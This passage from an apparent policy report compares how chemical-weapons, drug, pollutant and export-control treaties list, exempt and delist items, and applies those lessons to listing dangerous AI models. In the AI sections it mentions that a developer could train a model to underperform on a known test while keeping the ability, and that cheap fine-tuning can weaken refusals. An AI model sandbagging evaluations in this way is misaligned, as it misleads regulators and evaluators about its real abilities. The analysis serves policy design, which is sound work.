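3. The members have 90 days to object. If none does, the Council's recommendation stands.
4. An approved change takes effect for every member 180 days after the Director-General's notice, unless the Council recommends or the full conference decides on a different period.

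The first two periods both start when the proposal arrives, so a change that nobody opposes takes about 360 days. If any member objects, the conference decides at its next session, normally within a year. It tries to reach consensus, but Article VIII allows a two-thirds vote if that fails. A single state can therefore delay a change but cannot veto it the way it could under the Rotterdam Convention. A state whose proposal the Council has rejected can also object, which takes the proposal to the full conference.

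### From the Salisbury poisoning to the first new entries

Nobody completed this procedure during the treaty's first two decades in force. On 4 March 2018, an attacker in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists began developing in the 1970s, and accused Russia. Russia denied involvement and has consistently denied producing the agents.

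An OPCW team collected its own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical (Kelle, 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*). On 30 June the same agent poisoned two people in nearby Amesbury. One of them, Dawn Sturgess, had sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle and died nine days later.

None of the Novichoks was on a schedule, but the general purpose criterion had already made it illegal to use one as a weapon. Russia responded to the accusation by denying the facts, so the dispute was about who had carried out the attack.

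On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The Director-General evaluated the proposal in 59 days, and the Council recommended it on 14 January 2019. It would have taken effect in October 2019 if no state had objected.

Russia had submitted a rival proposal on 29 November. Costanzi and Koblentz describe its five parts. Two covered smaller portions of the families in the Western proposal, and a third added one more Novichok. The fourth covered carbamates, an unrelated type of nerve agent that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never turned into weapons. The Council could not agree whether the chemicals in the fifth part met the criteria for Schedule 1, and did not recommend the Russian proposal.

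In April 2019 Russia objected to the Western proposal, and the objection sent both the Western and Russian proposals to the full conference. Russia suggested merging them, but the Western sponsors refused. The OPCW's staff had concluded that the fifth part of Russia's proposal did not meet the criteria, and Russia dropped that part in September after consultations. The OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) lists these consultations.

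The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November. Richard Guthrie's report from the meeting, *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (CBW Events, 2019), says that the adoption took a few seconds and that delegates applauded. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that the Director-General called it the first update in the annex's history.

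The four new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the first proposal. Russia's objection had delayed the Western entries by about eight months. The objection could not have kept them out permanently if two thirds of the governments had been willing to vote for them, but it gave Russia time to get most of its own proposal adopted. Because the decision was made by consensus, Russia also accepted the listing of agents it denied having made. Kelle notes that the word "Novichok" does not appear in the annex, which may have made the listing easier for Russia to accept.

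### Why governments kept the agents off the list

Most of the delay in listing the Novichoks came before anybody proposed it. Costanzi and Koblentz report that Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but did not try to include them in the original schedules, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and methods and did not want to publicise a new class of nerve agents. Law in Action's *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals* quotes Koblentz on a further worry, that listing the agents would force governments to regulate their ingredients, which could burden the chemical industry and give enemies clues about how to make the agents.

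The worry about publicity was reasonable. An entry has to be precise enough for a company or customs laboratory to tell whether it covers a substance. But someone who wants to make a poison can read the same entry and learn which molecules governments consider deadly enough to ban, without testing large numbers of candidates.

Secrecy became harder to defend about a decade before the Salisbury attack, when Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published the agents' structures in a memoir. A poisoner could now read about the agents, while member states still had no routine duty to declare them. Listing them would still have revealed which of the conflicting published structures governments believed, and this could have helped a poisoner. But that risk has to be weighed against the years in which inspectors were not looking for the agents.

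Secrecy has also left so little public information about the four new entries that the OPCW has difficulty choosing suitable protective and detection equipment, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by an expert group of its Scientific Advisory Board. Even how toxic the Novichoks are is uncertain, since some computer studies disagree with the high toxicity Mirzayanov reported.

A late listing can also miss evidence, because states do not have to declare facilities that they dismantled before the new entries took effect. A month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks originated. Costanzi and Koblentz pointed out that if Russia finished the demolition by June 2020, it would not have to declare the site under the new rules.

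### Weapons the schedules still miss

In August 2020, about two months after the new entries took effect, somebody in Russia poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that the entries did not cover. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* explains that the agent apparently belonged to a different branch of the group. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned about this gap four months earlier. The third part of the Russian proposal listed only one compound, and they wanted governments to list its whole family, as governments had done with the two families in the Western proposal.

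In *The CWC Schedules*, a statement to the treaty's 2023 review conference, the academics Costanzi, Crowley and Dando made a broader case that the schedules lag behind science. They point out that governments drew up the schedules around the weapons programmes of the twentieth century. The 2019 changes added no precursors for the new agents. The schedules also contain only one chemical that acts on the central nervous system, only two biological toxins (ricin and saxitoxin), and none of the substances the human body uses to regulate itself, some of which could be turned into weapons.

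The legal reply is that the general purpose criterion already covers all of these, and the three academics agree. They began their statement by asking governments to reaffirm the criterion. They are concerned about what happens in practice, because companies declare listed chemicals, and inspectors and laboratories concentrate on them. The OPCW keeps a database of reference measurements for identifying chemicals. The Executive Council added data on the new agents in decisions made in 2021 and 2022, only after governments had listed those agents.

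Plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of most unlisted organic chemicals must declare themselves to the OPCW, which can inspect them. But a nerve agent is dangerous in far smaller amounts. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, but nobody did so in the treaty's first 25 years. In 2018 Britain did not even use the treaty's formal procedure for asking Russia for clarification. Kelle therefore questions whether the new entries solved the treaty's compliance problems or only hid them for a time. A longer list would help inspectors find undeclared work, but it would do little to deter a state that is willing to break the ban and expects no inspection.

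### Chemicals that AI might design

The OPCW expert group spent 2025 studying AI and published its findings in March 2026. It warned that thousands of chemicals similar to known warfare agents may be as lethal but fall outside the current controls. AI tools can propose new molecules, predict their toxicity and suggest ways to make them. The group cited a 2022 experiment in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues altered a commercial drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, some related to known agents.

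These were predictions, which did not require making the molecules. Making a nerve agent has required ingredients, equipment, and skill that chemists acquire through practice. The group thought that planning software and automated laboratories could reduce the need for that skill, and that software can already suggest routes from chemicals that no schedule covers. A list of precursors would then give less warning, because a poisoner could avoid buying anything on it.

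The group recommended that the OPCW use the same kind of AI tools to map chemicals similar to known agents and to look for "blind spots" in verification. The results could help inspectors recognise a new agent the first time somebody used it, and could suggest additions to the schedules. The annex would allow governments to act on good predictions, because a chemical's similarity to a listed one and its expected properties can count in favour of a Schedule 1 listing, even if nobody has ever used it. However, publishing a map of untried poisons and how to make them would be more dangerous than publishing the Novichok entries was. The OPCW could keep the map confidential and use it to prepare detectors, but companies would need to see any resulting schedule entries to comply with them.

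### Where purpose is hard to judge

The general purpose criterion worked well for the Novichoks because they have no known peaceful use. It has been less clear for drugs that act on the central nervous system. Police forces might want to spray such a drug to subdue people, and the treaty permits law enforcement without fully defining it. CBW Events attributes the ambiguity to compromises negotiators made to reach consensus. In 2003 the OPCW's scientific advisers thought it unlikely that anyone would find a drug with a sufficient margin of safety. Governments decided only in 2021 that spraying such drugs as an aerosol was inconsistent with law enforcement. The rule on types and quantities also needs work, and Costanzi and colleagues asked for guidelines on how to apply it.

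An AI treaty could contain a similar general prohibition, such as a ban on using any AI system to develop chemical weapons. It would cover a new model from the day of its release, so a slow listing procedure would do less harm. But many AI systems, like chlorine and unlike a Novichok, have both peaceful and harmful uses, and they lack the physical clues that reveal what somebody intends to do with chlorine. The same copy of a model can help design both medicines and poisons, as Urbina and colleagues showed by changing the settings of an ordinary drug-discovery model.

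A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it. The OPCW group suggested watching for unusual patterns of queries, anonymous access for sensitive work, and rapid design of new precursors without a clear commercial reason. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use downloaded copies. A ban based on purpose also would not cover an AI system that caused serious harm nobody intended. For such harm, the treaty would still depend on its list and on how quickly governments could add to it.

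## Listing single items or whole classes

The Novichok used against Alexei Navalny fell outside the new entries in the chemical weapons schedules, and drug makers exploit the same kind of gap. When governments ban a drug by name, a chemist can alter a small part of the molecule and sell an unlisted compound with much the same effect. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) uses the term "designer drugs" for substances that producers have modified slightly to get round controls.

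A treaty can list such variants one at a time as they appear, or it can use a class definition, which covers every item sharing a stated feature, such as a common chemical core. Drug control provides good evidence on how the two approaches compare, because the UN conventions mostly list single substances, while China and Britain have also banned whole classes.

### Scheduling under the drug conventions

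A state or the World Health Organization (WHO) can start the process of listing a drug by notifying the UN Secretary-General, according to UNODC's *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020). The notification gives the drug's chemical formula and supporting evidence, such as clinical data. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence then assesses how likely people are to abuse the drug, how much it harms their health and whether it has a medical use. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes on each substance separately.

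The Commission has less freedom under the 1961 convention, which covers drugs with effects like those of cannabis, cocaine or opium. It can accept or reject WHO's recommendation, but it cannot add a drug that WHO has not recommended. Under the 1971 convention, written for newer drugs such as amphetamines, the Commission must accept WHO's medical and scientific findings but can also consider economic, social, legal and administrative factors. It can then choose a different schedule from the one WHO recommended, or none. Abstentions do not count in votes under the 1961 convention, but a listing under the 1971 convention needs the votes of 36 of the 53 members, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

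WHO recommends adding a drug to Schedule I or II of the 1961 convention if its potential for abuse and its ill effects are similar to those of drugs already there, or if people can convert it into such a drug. But resemblance alone does not bring a drug under control. Each drug that governments want to add to the schedules needs its own review and vote. The convention has covered etonitazene, a synthetic opioid, from the start. UNODC received its first report of a close relative, isotonitazene, in 2019. By February 2026, it had reports of 34 drugs in this family, the nitazenes, from at least 37 countries, according to UNODC's *Increasing nitazene and orphine analogues (synthetic opioids)* (2026).

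### New drugs and listed drugs

By August 2026, 155 countries and territories had reported 1,525 new psychoactive substances (UNODC, 2026). At least 86 of these, or about 6 per cent, appear to be under international control. In March 2024 a speaker told the Commission that it had placed 78 under control since 2014, according to the informal transcript in CND Blog's *Item 5 implementation of the international drug control treaties Monday morning* (2024). UNODC's *Five NPS and one medicine "scheduled" at the 68th Session* (2025) and *Three NPS placed under international control at the 69th Session* (2026) report another eight. The total may be slightly higher, because the speaker may not have counted the decisions of the 2024 session.

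New drugs appear much faster than the Commission lists them. In UNODC's 2025/6 reporting period, countries reported 110 substances for the first time. UNODC announced that WHO's committee planned to critically review five new substances in October 2026.

Most of the 1,525 substances probably do not need a treaty listing. UNODC estimates that the average new substance lasts less than two years in a national market. It uses countries' reports to help WHO identify the drugs that persist, spread and do the most harm. A list covering only 6 per cent of the substances could include most of the danger, as long as producers did not replace each listed drug with something just as harmful.

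The evidence on single listings is mixed. UNODC (2021) looked at ten drugs that the Commission scheduled in 2015. For most, fewer countries reported the drug after the decision, but the decline had often begun earlier, perhaps because countries had already banned the drug or producers had switched to substitutes in anticipation. The stimulant mephedrone was an exception, with more countries reporting it from 2018 onwards.

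The opioid brorphine came under international control in 2022. The number of countries reporting it fell from four in 2021 to one in 2023, according to UNODC's *Emerging analogues of brorphine* (2025). But from 2024, countries reported several of its variants for the first time, including chlorphine and cychlorphine. The numbers are small, but one would expect this pattern if producers were working around the listing.

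### Class bans in China and Britain

The scientific literature describes more than 1,400 variants of fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, according to *Antinociceptive Effect and Hyperalgesia of Fentanyl and Its Analogues*. Countries have reported more than 80 to UNODC, and the 1961 convention lists fourteen. China also listed fentanyls individually at first. Its 1996 catalogue contained fentanyl and eleven variants, according to *The Evolving Regulatory Landscape for Fentanyl*. China placed the entire class under control in May 2019 and did the same in May 2021 for many families of synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate the effects of cannabis.

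Britain lists some drugs individually and others by class, using what are called generic definitions. A 1977 definition covers variants of phenethylamine, so the stimulant PMMA was illegal in Britain almost forty years before the UN listed it in 2016. But officials still had to gather evidence of harm before they could add a new chemical family. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 went much further by banning the supply of any substance that stimulates or depresses brain function, with exceptions such as food, alcohol and medicines, so officials no longer had to identify a drug or its family before the ban applied.

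*Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) examines which drug controls worked by comparing the dates of British, Chinese and UN controls with laboratory detections of drugs in deaths in England, Wales and Northern Ireland from 2007 to 2022. Detections of synthetic cannabinoids fell from 112 in 2021, the year of China's class ban, to 14 in 2022. Detections of one of these drugs, ADB-BUTINACA, fell from 33 to one. Most of the British controls had come earlier and had much less visible effect.

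Three of the 14 detections in 2022 involved two compounds outside the Chinese definition. One lacked part of the usual structure, and the other had a different chemical link in the middle. Producers had apparently begun to find ways around the class ban as well.

The study is descriptive, with no statistical tests and only one full year of data after the 2021 ban. Changes in policing, prices or users' tastes could explain some of the fall. The effect of a ban's breadth is also hard to separate from the effect of its location, because China's class ban applied in the country where many of these drugs were made. Britain had broad laws too, but it mostly imported the drugs. Sharp falls also sometimes followed China's controls on named drugs. Carfentanil, which China controlled by name in 2017, appeared in 51 British deaths that year and in none from 2018 to 2022. However, four fentanyl variants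 that China had named in 2015 kept appearing until 2020. On this evidence, where a ban applies seems to matter at least as much as how broad it is.

Customs data on fentanyl are consistent with this. *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care* reports that seizures of fentanyl shipped directly from China fell from over 116 kilograms in 2017 to under 200 grams in 2019. The class ban applied for only part of 2019, so it may not account for the whole drop. The figures exclude ingredients that Chinese suppliers sold to drug makers elsewhere. China announced controls on two more fentanyl ingredients in 2025, according to UNODC's *Announcement of class scheduling of 'nitazene' analogues* (2025).

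Britain's 2016 act had less encouraging results. In *Deaths from novel psychoactive substances in England, Wales and Northern Ireland*, Deen, Claridge and colleagues (2021) compared deaths in the three years before and after it. They counted only drugs that earlier British laws did not control when the act took effect. Deaths in which laboratories found at least one of these drugs rose from 91 to 202, an increase of 122 per cent. (The study gives 222 per cent, which is the later figure as a percentage of the earlier one.) Other drug deaths rose by only 8 per cent.

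Within the total, deaths involving the new stimulants fell from 36 to 8, while those involving synthetic cannabinoids rose from 38 to 157. Among those who died, the share with no history of drug abuse fell from 21 to 7 per cent, and the share who were homeless rose from 2 to 12 per cent. Closing the shops that sold these drugs openly may have protected casual users but not people who bought from street dealers. Comparing two periods cannot show how many people would have died without the act, and the number might have been higher.

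Rock and colleagues suggest that the act drove some stimulant users back to cocaine. The act may have added to the rise in cocaine detections, but their data show that the rise began before it. Detections more than doubled from 232 in 2010 to 502 in 2015, then rose steeply after 2016.

### From fentanyls to nitazenes and orphines

A class ban is harder to evade, because a chemist has to find a different core structure rather than just change a side chain. Colombo Plan (2026), an intergovernmental organisation in Asia and the Pacific, argues that producers have switched to a new core structure twice. After China banned the fentanyls as a class in 2019, nitazenes from China began to appear around the world. China banned the nitazenes as a class in July 2025, and orphines, the family that includes brorphine, then spread. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* also links the arrival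 of nitazenes and other new opioids to class bans on fentanyls in China and the United States.

The timing fits the first shift better than the second. UNODC reports that orphine detections increased after China banned nitazenes, but cychlorphine had been spreading since 2024, and UNODC had announced several new orphines by May 2025. The ban may have accelerated a change already under way. Producers may have expected the ban, especially after Britain adopted a generic definition of nitazenes in January 2025, or they may have been reacting to earlier listings of individual drugs.

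Producers could take the new families from old pharmaceutical research. A Swiss company made the first nitazenes in the late 1950s while looking for a safer painkiller than morphine. In decades of published research, producers can find other abandoned drugs that no class definition covers. The replacement may also be more dangerous than the drug it replaces. According to UNODC, cychlorphine is more potent than fentanyl and depressed breathing in mice at lower doses.

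### Substitutes for listed chemicals

Industrial chemicals have the same problem even when nobody is trying to break the law. Governments listed the flame retardant decaBDE under the Stockholm Convention in 2017. Manufacturers still needed a flame retardant, and many chose a similar chemical, DBDPE. Norway nominated DBDPE in 2026, arguing that its production and use had grown over the past decade largely because it replaced decaBDE. The National Law Review reports that the EU alone imports between 10,000 and 100,000 tons a year. The EU concluded in 2025 that DBDPE was very persistent and very bioaccumulative, but the chemical must still pass through all of POPRC's stages before the COP can list it.

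The convention does cover some chemicals in groups. PFAS, or per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, are a large family of fluorinated chemicals that companies use in products such as firefighting foam and water-repellent coatings. Governments listed PFOS and its salts in 2009, PFOA in 2019, PFHxS in 2022 and a group of longer-chain acids in 2025. The last three entries also cover salts and related compounds, so each is a small class. A company can comply with all four entries and still switch to a PFAS that none of them covers.

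The EU is moving towards a single restriction on all PFAS. Five European countries proposed it in January 2023. In November 2026 the European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis supported banning PFAS as a group, with exceptions for particular uses, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026). The European Commission still has to draft the restriction, and member states have to vote on it.

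With a ban on the whole family, regulators would not have to restrict each new PFAS separately, but they would have to decide which uses to allow across a very large range of products. The committee did not assess eight other sectors in detail, including printing, machinery and military applications. It recommended exempting all uses in those sectors until someone could evaluate them.

### The costs of a broad definition

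Companies may have trouble telling what a class contains. When governments listed medium-chain chlorinated paraffins in 2025, they covered chains of 14 to 17 carbon atoms with at least 45 per cent chlorine by weight. Even with this definition, an aerospace industry association told POPRC later that year that it had identified 82 chemical registry numbers to investigate. It also had to consider longer-chain products that might contain some of the listed chemicals, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

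POPRC helps with such problems by preparing indicative lists, which name examples of the chemicals that a group entry covers. At the same meeting, Xiao, the Chinese member, asked whether the PFAS lists were part of the convention and whether the COP had to adopt them. Buser, the Swiss member, said they were meant to guide governments. The chair, Dawson, explained that the legal duty came from the definition in the treaty's annex. The lists are not exhaustive, so a chemical can fall under the ban even if they don't name it.

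Dawson's answer is legally sensible but leaves a practical problem. A customs officer can search for a name much more easily than interpret a chemical definition, so officials and companies may treat the guide as law. Xiao wanted the COP to consider clarifying the lists' status. He also persuaded the committee to remove its reference to the list for PFOS, arguing that the convention already defined that entry clearly.

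A class can also include substances that the available tests miss. UNODC warns that many nitazene test strips react to only a few nitazenes and often miss a subgroup called the desnitazenes, so a negative result cannot establish that a sample is outside the class. The strips do not detect orphines at all, and some give a false positive when heroin contains a lot of caffeine.

Defining a class by its effects can make it hard to tell what the class covers. Critics of Britain's 2016 act said its wording could cover flowers, perfume and incense. Courts have also had to consider whether particular substances affect the brain directly or indirectly, which has made trials longer and more expensive.

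Broad classes can also include useful substances. Doctors use the fentanyl variants alfentanil, remifentanil and sufentanil as medicines, and vets use carfentanil on large animals. Researchers who want to study other variants may need a separate permit for each, from an agency that is slow to decide. *Combating illicit fentanyl* raises this concern but still recommends that India adopt a class ban, because Indian law already contains exceptions for scientific research. How much research a ban prevents will depend largely on how those exceptions work, such as whether a chemist comparing thirty compounds to find a safer painkiller needs one permit for the project or thirty separate ones.

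### When a modified AI model is still the listed one

A variant of an AI model is much easier to make than a variant of a drug. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can change its parameters without a laboratory or chemical ingredients. If a treaty identified a listed model by its exact file, changing a single parameter would produce an unlisted file.

Two kinds of class definition could prevent this. One, based on ancestry, would cover every model derived from a listed one. The other, based on measured behaviour, would cover every model that reached a stated score on a test of a dangerous ability, such as planning the synthesis of a nerve agent.

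| Change | What the developer does | Ancestry | Measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the listed model further on new data | Covers the result, even if the dangerous ability has gone | Covers it if the ability remains |
| Compression | Stores the parameters less precisely or removes some of them | Covers the result | Covers it unless the model has become too weak |
| Merging | Combines the parameters of several models | Covers the result if one listed parent is enough | Covers it if the ability survives |
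| Distillation | Trains another model to imitate the listed model's answers | Covers the result only if the definition extends to training data | Covers it if the new model has learnt the ability |
| Separate training | Builds an equally capable model independently | Does not cover it | Covers it |

A related question is when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider. Under the indicative threshold in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

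Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token by a common rule of thumb, so this model would take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If another company fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, that takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or one millionth of the original compute. To cross the threshold of one third of the original compute, or 10²⁵ FLOP, the company would need to train the model on more than 3.3 trillion tokens.

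Yet 10 million tokens can be enough to teach a model a specialised subject or to weaken its trained refusal to help with dangerous requests. The one-third threshold is therefore a poor guide to whether a modified model is more dangerous, though it makes sense if the aim is to spare a small company that adapts a model for customer service from a provider's full duties.

A treaty could instead treat any modification that uses less than one third of the original compute as the same listed model. That would cover ordinary fine-tuning and compression, but it would leave other gaps. Three companies could modify the model in turn, each using 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Together they would add 90 per cent of the original compute, but none would cross the threshold if officials counted each company's work separately. If officials added the work together, the second company would cross it, and the modified model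 would no longer be listed. Because that model might be more capable than the original, the listing would need to apply until the new model had been assessed.

Distillation does not fit the rule well either. Training a new 70-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of the listed model's answers would take about 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.4 per cent of the original compute. Measured by compute, the new model looks like a minor modification, but it contains none of the original's parameters. It could still have learnt some of the original's dangerous abilities, and without the training records, investigators might struggle to show where they came from.

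Defining a class by ancestry works best for close copies. Investigators can compare the parameters of two models, and an honest developer can document which model it started from. The approach has the same weakness as China's definitions based on a chemical core, because a model with a different origin falls outside the class even if it can do the same harm. The class would also include many harmless models, such as a compressed version too weak to help a poisoner.

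Listing models by their measured behaviour would deal better with substitutes, since a new model would not be exempt merely because it had a different origin. The British act takes a similar approach by defining a drug by what it does to the brain, and a behavioural list for AI would lead to similar arguments about proof. A model's score depends on how well the testers question it and what tools they give it. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a known test while leaving the ability largely intact. A score just below the threshold would therefore be weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, just as a negative test strip is weak evidence that a drug contains no nitazenes.

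A definition by purpose, like the general purpose criterion for chemical weapons, would be most useful for prosecuting misuse. The developer of a general-purpose model could not use it to decide whether to seek approval before release, because most of the model's users would have no harmful purpose.

Listing models by both ancestry and behaviour would work better than using either alone. The treaty could control a model derived from a listed one until tests showed that it lacked the dangerous ability, and control any other model once tests showed that it had the ability. One test could clear a whole group of weaker versions, which would avoid the problem fentanyl researchers face with separate permits. Those versions would need a new test after any further training, because fine-tuning could restore the ability.

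## Exemptions and removal from the list

The effect of a listing depends on which uses stay legal. In 2025 governments put medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, chemicals that make plastics flexible, on the Stockholm Convention's list for elimination. Companies can still use them for a time in ammunition paint, leather, window sealant and cables for buildings, and some military exemptions last until 2041. A country whose factories mainly supply those uses may notice little difference for years.

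### Temporary and open-ended exemptions

Most exemptions under the Stockholm Convention are "specific exemptions", which are temporary. To use one, a state enters its name in a public register. Under Article 4, the registration normally lapses five years after the listing takes effect, though the COP can extend it by up to five years. Once no state remains on the register for a particular use, no state can register for it again.

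In 2025, South Korea asked to extend its exemption for firefighting foams containing the chemical PFOA, which was due to expire in June 2026. It had decided to replace the foams but had not finished. Many delegates had reservations about allowing continued use, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. South Korea wanted an extension until 2031 and got one until June 2030. The COP can also ask states to justify an exemption. According to the decision on InforMEA, it invited states registered to use PFOI, the chemical involved in making some inhalers, to justify their need for it by 1 December 2025.

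"Acceptable purposes", which appear in Annex B, have no expiry date. The best-known is spraying DDT against the insects that spread malaria and other diseases. A state that wants to spray DDT for this purpose must notify the secretariat, follow WHO guidelines and use DDT only where it has no safe, effective and affordable alternative. The COP reviews the need for DDT at least every three years. In 2025 many countries, particularly in Africa, said they could not stop using it that year. The COP agreed that malaria control still justified DDT in a few specific settings.

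An expiry date could have forced those malaria programmes to stop before they had a substitute. But when an acceptable purpose has no expiry date, users never have to ask for more time, and opponents have to win support for ending it. They sometimes succeed, as in 2019, when governments cut the acceptable purposes for the fluorinated chemical PFOS from a long list to one, baits for leaf-cutting ants.

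### Exemptions the committee never reviewed

Governments can add exemptions to the ones POPRC recommends, and the number of requests in 2025 surprised some delegates. For chlorpyrifos, governments ruled out a general exemption for farming and then negotiated over combinations of crop and pest. Many cited food security and said the alternatives were unproven in their own conditions. For MCCPs, governments argued about their use in PVC in buildings, and eventually allowed MCCPs in PVC for construction but not in products such as flooring and wallpaper for living spaces. The talks ran well into the second week, when many delegations' specialists had gone home.

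POPRC discussed the results that autumn. IPEN, a network of anti-pollution groups, complained that governments had added many exemptions "just in case", without justification or review, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025). An observer from South Africa said the COP seemed to have undone the committee's work. She wanted states requesting an exemption to show they had assessed several alternatives.

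Seppälä, the Finnish member, explained that some countries had examined their uses only after the committee made its recommendation, and that some sectors, such as defence, had not provided information in time. Joswa Aoudou of Cameroon welcomed the COP's flexibility because he thought the committee had disregarded evidence for some of the requests.

Some late requests reflect real needs, but a government that has not surveyed its industry also has good reason to guess which exemptions it needs, because an unnecessary exemption does it almost no harm and a missing one could close a factory. South Africa's proposal would discourage guessing, but it would not make a defence ministry disclose its uses any sooner. Once exemptions are granted, the register helps by showing which ones nobody has claimed. Even the EU, which asked governments to stop bringing unreviewed exemptions to the COP, had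 requested some for military uses of MCCPs.

### Reopening the UV-328 listing

The mistake over aircraft in the UV-328 listing began when the airline industry wrongly assured POPRC that it was already replacing the additive in sealant tape and adhesives. After governments listed UV-328 in 2023, it turned up in those products, affecting nearly 4,000 aircraft due to go to more than 60 countries. At 8 or 9 grams per aircraft, the total is roughly 35 kilograms.

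Ethiopia proposed a five-year exemption. The EU's negotiating position, published by EU Monitor, was to support it for as short a period as possible. Governments had never before reopened a listing to add an exemption, and many feared that companies would have less reason to help POPRC if they could wait and ask the COP for an exemption afterwards. The COP therefore called the case extraordinary, cited the small quantities involved and strongly urged governments not to use the amendment procedure this way again. The exemption, set out in the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025), permits use but not production and expires by the end of 2030.

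IPEN objected that the COP had also exempted coatings, in a closed session and without documented evidence, and that this could increase the use of UV-328 to 200 times what the industry had requested. If so, use could rise from 35 kilograms to about seven tonnes. This objection is more serious than the one about precedent, because the small quantity was a main reason for making an exception.

The correction was also slow. Governments agreed to it in May 2025, but the UN sent the formal notice only on 9 October, and the exemption could not take effect until a year after that. An AI treaty would need a faster way to correct a listing that covered the wrong thing.

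### How an item leaves a list

An exemption leaves the item on the list. The rules for removing it altogether vary more than the rules for adding it.

| List | Route to removal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| CITES Appendix I | Move to Appendix II, followed by a period of monitoring | Two thirds of those voting, at each step |
| 1961 narcotics convention | WHO recommends a change, then the Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes | Majority of those voting |
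| Rotterdam Convention | A party submits new information, then the expert committee reviews it | Consensus |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The same procedure as for adding a chemical | No objection, or a decision by the full conference |
| Stockholm Convention | General procedure for amending the annexes | Consensus, or three quarters of those voting |

CITES has the most detailed safeguards. Under Resolution Conf. 9.24, governments can move a species from Appendix I to Appendix II only if it no longer meets the criteria for Appendix I and the proposal satisfies one of several precautionary conditions. For example, there may be no demand for the species in international trade, or the countries where it lives may manage and police the trade well enough. Before removing an Appendix I species from the lists altogether, governments must move it to Appendix II and monitor the effects of trade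 over at least two intervals between conferences, usually about six years.

Governments can also relax the controls within an appendix. The saiga, an antelope whose horn people use in traditional medicine, was already on Appendix II when governments set a zero quota for commercial exports of wild specimens in 2019. Kazakhstan's herds had fallen to a few tens of thousands of animals in the early 2000s, but they had begun to recover by 2019 and reached several million by 2025. That year governments eased the restriction for Kazakhstan but kept the species on Appendix II. Keeping it listed makes sense because poachers elsewhere can pass off their horn as legal horn from a healthy herd, and permits help officials check where a shipment came from.

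The 1961 convention's strictest list, Schedule IV, is for drugs that governments consider especially dangerous and of little medical value. WHO's experts did not formally review cannabis until 2018, more than half a century after it was added to Schedule IV. They recommended removing it because it had medical uses and did not carry the same risk of death as other drugs on the list, such as fentanyl variants. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs agreed in December 2020 by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, so states still had to limit it to medical and scientific use. The proposal would have failed under the 1971 convention, which requires 36 votes for a change.

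Governments can remove a chemical from the Stockholm Convention's lists, but they never have. Article 8 describes only additions, but Article 22 lets governments amend the annexes, and nothing in it prevents them from deleting an entry. They used Article 22 to loosen the UV-328 entry. The convention sets no test for removal and does not require POPRC to review a proposed removal.

### Why lists grow more easily than they shrink

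Banning a chemical does not change its half-life, so one would expect few removals from the Stockholm list. If the list never shrinks, that may simply be because the substances on it are still dangerous.

Even when the evidence about a listed item changes, few people have a reason to act on it. Producers have closed their factories or switched to a substitute, and companies rarely pay to study a product they cannot sell. Officials also risk more by removing an item than by keeping a useless control, because the public can trace a death to the removal, while the losses from the control are spread over people who may never notice them.

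Some procedures add to this bias. The US Entity List names foreign companies and other organisations that exporters cannot supply without a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, a committee of officials from several departments adds names by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list. The Rotterdam Convention's consensus rule is more even, because it gives every government a veto over additions as well as removals.

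Export controls on technology have shrunk more often, because exporters keep losing sales and once-rare technology becomes common. Certain drones used to need a licence on national security grounds if they could fly for more than 30 minutes. In August 2026 BIS raised that limit to three hours but kept its restrictions on military buyers and uses, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026). Controls on encryption and computers shrank in the same way, on a much larger scale.

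### Strong encryption, from munition to consumer product

During the Cold War the United States put encryption on its Munitions List, along with missiles and tanks. Companies needed State Department approval to export it, because the government wanted its intelligence agencies to still be able to read foreign messages. From 1992 the government quickly approved exports of mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, cracked a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days by trying keys on idle computers.

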